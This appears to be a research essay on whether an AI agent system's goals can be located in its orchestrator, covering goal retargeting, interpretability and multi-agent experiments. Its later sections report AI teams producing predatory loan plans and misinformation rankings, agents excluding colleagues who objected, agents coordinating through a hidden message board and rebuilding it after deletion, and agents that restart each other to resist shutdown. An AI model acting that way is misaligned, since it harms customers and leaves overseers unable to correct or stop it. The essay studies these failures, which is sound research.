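Known networks provide little evidence of a search with a separate goal. The Sokoban network forms and revises plans, but researchers found no representation of how good each plan is. The maze network represented its goals redundantly, in several parts of the network. Wentworth argues from human flexibility. One of his colleagues had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates, and Wentworth concludes that the colleague must have some general ability that accepts new goals. Language models are similarly flexible,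 but this shows only that they accept the goals they are given, and a prompt can already change those.

To change a system's own goal, researchers would have to find the search that starts all the others. Wentworth expects a general search to call itself on smaller problems, so he would replace only the goal of the outermost search. In the payments example, the outermost goal might be to get the job marked complete, and an inner goal might be to find the line of code that rounds the tax. If researchers replaced only the inner goal, the orchestrator would soon return to pursuing the outer one.

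Researchers have better prospects of representing the goal that people want, since they can already read many concepts from activations. But a goal like "correct the receipt without weakening any check" combines several concepts, and Wentworth expects that people would have to compose it from the network's own concepts. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that the relevant concepts may exist in the network but be too fuzzy to serve as targets.

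Current tools can't reliably find and connect the parts. Auditors using them usually miss a planted motive if they lack the training data, and attempts to change a single planned rhyme fail about half the time. A model that understood what researchers were looking for might also hide its goal. Wentworth would therefore retarget the search repeatedly during training, but researchers would then need tools that can recognise a search that is only partly formed.

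Even with perfect tools, the search might depend on its old goal. A standard method for finding routes, called A*, ranks each point n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching n and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. In a maze, h can be the straight-line distance to the destination, ignoring walls. This estimate works for any destination, and Wentworth expects trained networks to use general shortcuts of this kind. The safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that a powerful search would need estimates specialised for its goal. Another commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose estimates of who is winning would be little use for collecting as many pawns as possible.

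Shah also points out that a network can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, and then the result would depend mostly on how it generated those ten. If all ten of an orchestrator's plans accept a passing test as proof of a correct receipt, a better criterion for choosing among them won't make it check the receipts. Wentworth answers that the search itself generates subgoals and shortcuts, so a new outer goal would change the proposed plans too. Whether the plans would change depends on the network's structure, which researchers have not established for any large language model.

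The proposal also leaves people to choose the right goal, and Wentworth does not consider it robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. People could probably notice and correct a bad goal in a shop's orchestrator. Finding a model's search and its goal would be useful even if researchers could not edit them directly, because developers could retrain the model and check whether the goal had changed.

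### The state of interpretability in December 2026

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months. For years its main aim was to explain neural networks fully, by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

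Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He found that ordinary improvements to the design of an image model made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers could study networks without first training a second network to untangle them. They would still have to work out how a preference, such as one for work that looks finished, arises from many neurons acting together.

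### Orchestrators simple enough to read

The fourth premise is most plausible when the orchestrator is ordinary code. For the payments software, an engineer could write a program that requests eight repairs from the patch writer and rejects any that edits a test file. It would run the tests from a locked copy, apply the shortest repair that passes, and call a person if none does. A programmer could read every rule this program follows and predict how changing one would affect its behaviour. Nobody can yet reliably predict the effects of editing a language model's activations.

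However, such an orchestrator may decide very little. Suppose there are about a million (2²⁰) possible small edits to the shop's code. The patch writer narrows them to eight, which takes 17 bits of selection, and the orchestrator picks one of the eight, which takes 3. Those 3 bits can still matter, because the rule against editing tests blocks a failure that the engineer knows about. But if all eight repairs return the expected total only for the receipt in the test, the orchestrator will apply the shortest one anyway.

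Code also can't handle decisions that its programmers did not foresee. For example, the test may be wrong, or a correct repair may unexpectedly change what some customers pay. The orchestrator can refer such cases to a person, which is slow, or to a language model, which moves the decision out of code that people can read.

A small language model with written goals could make more of these decisions. Researchers have explained some small networks, such as the Sokoban one, in considerable detail. But not every tool works better on smaller models. Introspection adapters produced correct reports 77.3% of the time in a model with 14 billion parameters, but only 37.7% in one with 0.6 billion.

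A small orchestrator may also lack the know-how to decide well. In PLAN-AND-ACT, even a planner with 70 billion parameters hindered a trained executor when the planner itself was untrained. An orchestrator with little knowledge of software would have to rely on the patch writer's account of what was wrong, which repairs were possible and whether the chosen one had worked. That account would largely determine how the orchestrator pursued its goals, even if those goals were easy to read.

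A readable orchestrator is therefore most useful when people can specify its decisions in advance, as in installing routine updates or issuing refunds under fixed rules. It could also enforce a few strict limits on more open-ended work, but engineers would still need to examine the models that propose actions within those limits.

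## Goals that belong to the whole system and to no single part

The fifth premise of the localization claim is that the system pursues what its orchestrator pursues. A worker with its own goals could make this false. The premise can also fail when every worker does exactly what the orchestrator asked, because the results of separate tasks may combine into something nobody wanted.

### Two workers and a double charge

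Suppose the shop's orchestrator hands out two tasks. One worker has to reduce failed payments, so it writes code that repeats a charge if the shop's system has not processed the bank's confirmation within five seconds. The other has to reduce server costs, so it makes the system process confirmations in batches every ten seconds. Each change works well alone. But together they cause about half of the shop's customers to pay twice, because confirmations wait up to ten seconds for the next batch and about half of them wait more than five.

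The system now double-charges people as reliably as if someone had designed it to. Neither worker aims at this, and the orchestrator's plan includes only fewer failures and lower costs. But a reliable result is not necessarily a goal. If the bank started rejecting duplicate charges, no part of the system would look for another way to take the money. The actor-critic learner is different because its two parts together adapt to whatever brings reward, although neither part has reward as its utility.

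Agents have produced similar results in experiments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

### A consultancy and a software team

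*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent on 12 tasks. An AI organization, in the paper's sense, is a team whose agents have different roles, communicate, and work toward a common goal. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role in the team and also served as the single agent, so a difference in weights cannot explain the results.

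Ten of the tasks went to a consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The researchers based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against, such as discriminatory lending. Language models then scored the proposals on business and ethics. The business score covered qualities such as originality, practicality, savings and speed. The ethics score came from eight questions adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave.

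The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager divided the work among coders, who approved one another's code. One program had to recommend 50 news articles, and the researchers had given false stories higher expected view counts. Total views determined the business score, and the share of misinformation determined the ethics score. The other program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the cheapest policies missed cases.

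The teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics, on average. The contrast was especially large when a bank asked how to make its loans more profitable. Its best customers, by revenue, were often poorer households and members of minorities who refinanced or paid late fees. The single agent refused to target them and proposed products that would improve customers' finances. The organization proposed finding low-income areas, selling loans designed to be refinanced, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. Shen and colleagues give these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

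| | Business | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| AI organization | 0.8 | 0.35 |

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns full marks for ethics, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap across the consultancy tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the organizations' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal.

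### How the ethical aim got lost

Shen and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' messages and code. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always reasoned explicitly about ethics. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents that did web searches or financial projections just completed their tasks. Some ignored emails from agents that objected, then left those agents out of later emails. Others accepted a harmful proposal and added a caveat. In the software team, no agent kept track of the ethical aim for the whole system.

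One run of the news task shows how far the parts can diverge. The team's documentation gave minimising misinformation as a goal. But another agent had written code that ranked articles by

0.7m + 0.3c

where m is the article's misinformation score and c is the program's confidence. An article with m = 0.9 and c = 0.8 gets 0.87, while a more accurate one with m = 0.1 and the same confidence gets 0.31. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommendations, which drew 4.1 million views. In the corresponding single-agent run, the program multiplied an article's engagement score by (1 − 0.7m), and the figures were 20% and 2.7 million.

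The team's ranking formula does not include views. It would make sense for a list of articles that fact-checkers should examine first, so the coder may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. The recommendations attracted many views only because false stories were more popular in the data. Someone who judged the system by its results could still easily conclude that it was sacrificing accuracy for popularity.

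The loan task is a less pure example, because the client asked for higher profits and the agents were trying to provide them. But the organization pursued profit without a limit that the same model observed when working alone. This still counts against the fifth premise, since a manager that would have refused the whole task can lead a team that completes it.

The proposed cause is less certain than the scores. Shen and colleagues inferred it from reading records of the runs, and the agents' behaviour could have several causes at once.

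### Models and tasks with a smaller gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how much lower the organizations scored on ethics than single agents.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

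The gap between single agents and organizations nearly disappeared in the consultancy and on the sepsis task. On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics score of both by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. A better-behaved model can therefore improve a team's behavior and still leave the team less careful than the model is alone.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models did not. GPT-4.1 lacked a large gap partly because its single agents also scored low on ethics. Teams running GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format and were less effective than single agents. Neither result shows that the safety of those models carries over to teams.

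How the consultancy was organized made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without. The only feature with a substantial effect was the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics. All the tasks were designed to set business against ethics, so the results do not measure how often an ordinary team would behave this way.

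### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that a group can lack safety properties that all its members have. One such property is corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. For example, two agents might each stop when an engineer tells them to, but also restart the other if they find it switched off. The engineer could stop either one, but could not shut down the pair by stopping them one at a time.

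The review also describes an incident in which OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently on cybersecurity tests coordinated through an unintended channel and attacked another company. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI once cleared the agents' hidden message board without noticing what it was, but the agents eventually set it up again.

Anderson offers two overlapping explanations. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may itself count as an agent that was less aligned than its members. The evidence is incomplete. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models less inclined to refuse, and agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

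### When a group has aims of its own

Philosophers considered a version of the second explanation long before AI agents existed, because people routinely say that companies and governments want things. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are and states encoding how it would like them to be, and can act on both. The definition doesn't require a single body or brain, so an organized group can qualify.

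List decides whether a group is an agent by asking whether attributing agency to it is indispensable for explaining its behaviour. If so, there is a provisional reason to believe that the group really is an agent. Economists explain firms this way, by treating them as single decision-makers. Workers on strike act together but do not qualify, because their individual aims explain the strike. For List, successfully predicting something by treating it as an agent is evidence that it is one, whereas for Dennett this predictability is what agency consists in.

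List and Philip Pettit have also argued that a group can hold an attitude that none of its members holds. Suppose three reviewers assess a patch for the payments software. The runtime takes a majority vote on each of three questions and accepts the patch if all three results are yes.

| | Is the receipt right? | Is the charge unchanged? | Are the tests intact? | Would accept the patch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
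| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted by the rule |

Every reviewer would reject the patch, but the group accepts it because the rule in the runtime produces that decision. An engineer could find the rule, but not by reading the orchestrator's goals or asking the reviewers about theirs.

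The AI organizations meet List's three conditions only loosely. Their emails, documents and code represent the task, but in the news example the documents and code contradicted each other about what the system should do. The loan consultancy's closest thing to a desire is the client's profit target, which came from outside. The consultancy can act by producing a proposal, but it gets no feedback from the world, so the experiment could not show whether it would keep pursuing profit after a setback.

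The best evidence for a group aim is that the other agents bypassed those who objected and completed the proposal, much as a single agent would get around an obstacle. But agents that care about finishing narrow tasks, and give little weight to emails about anything else, would do the same. Because the members' aims explain the outcome, List's test gives no reason to attribute a further aim to the group.

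The agents that rebuilt their message board come closer to having a goal that belongs to the group, since the group recovered something it needed after losing it. But many similar agents stuck on similar tasks might look for help in the same place without sharing an aim. Anthropic found that agents running the same model often make the same choice independently. When 30 of them started work on a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their copy of the code.

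### The case for blaming delegation

A defender of the localization claim can reply that these teams were badly managed, and that the orchestrator should have repeated the ethical limits in every task and made someone responsible for the finished product. On this view, the system had no aim of its own, and better delegation would have made it pursue the goal its orchestrator was supposed to pursue.

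*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some support. In its experiments, agents acting for different users competed for a shared resource, and the researchers compared them with one coordinator that served everyone. When the resource was a computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With a lead instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

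In another experiment, agents had to get repairs into a shared program before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, and 97% once everyone knew the order of priority and a lead dropped the last repair. Teams that knew the order did about as well without a lead, so clear priorities may matter more than having one. These experiments measured how well agents served their users, not whether a lead would preserve an ethical limit.

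Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem supports the same conclusion. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state, and that a shared record of which statements still needed proof solved the problem. The agents' goal stayed the same, but they now had the information to work toward it together.

Other evidence suggests the repair may be harder than the reply implies. Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps did not close the ethics gap. Reviewers in the software team tended to run existing tests and approve the code without checking it against their own work. One had written a balanced ranking method, yet approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 14 kinds of failure, grouped under system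 design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. It concludes that these failures require more sophisticated solutions.

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of structure. It argues that institutions can get reliable collective behaviour from unreliable members, as human organizations do, and that developers can enforce a separation of duties by controlling which information each agent sees. Drexler's open agency relies on a similar idea. But restricting information also has a drawback. The consultancy's narrow specialists ignored ethics partly because they saw only a fragment of the problem. Developers can withhold the patch writer's justifications from a reviewer, but they still have to tell the reviewer that the tests must stay intact.

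Even if the delegation reply is right, it supports only a weaker version of the fifth premise. The system would pursue its orchestrator's goal provided the orchestrator passes on every part of that goal and the results combine as it expects. An engineer would have to check the orchestrator's goals, the instructions each worker received, and how the finished parts fit together.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

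Researchers could test whether a result comes from poor delegation or from an aim of the whole organization by changing the team's circumstances and checking whether the result recurs. They would first need to give each agent the whole task alone, as Shen and colleagues did with Opus 4.1, to check that the aim does not belong to the individual model.

| Change | If delegation was at fault | If the organization has its own aim |
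|---|---|---|
| State the ethical limit in every task | The team respects the limit | The team finds ways around it |
| Block the method that produced the bad result | The result disappears | The team reaches it by another method |
| Give the team a different overall goal | The old result disappears | The old result keeps returning |

The first change is the easiest to make but the least conclusive. If the gap closed, delegation would be the better explanation, but if it stayed open, the workers might be bad at following the limit. *Worse Together* found a case like this in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments for patients. When the facts arrived over several calls, some agent eventually held all the necessary facts for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. Stricter instructions raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios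 from 70.5% to 95.3%, so the agents had been able to do the job.

The other two changes test for persistence, which distinguishes a goal from the double charge in the payments system. For the news task, researchers could remove every false article and see whether the team began to promote misleading ones in some other way. They would have to repeat this with agents that had no memory of the earlier method, because otherwise one agent could be pursuing the result and persuading the rest.

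*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) uses software suited to such experiments. Its agents share a goal and run a model that its developer has already trained for alignment, and researchers can set each agent's role, tools and connections separately. Researchers could therefore keep the model and the overall task fixed while changing only which agents know about the ethical limit and which can stop the work.
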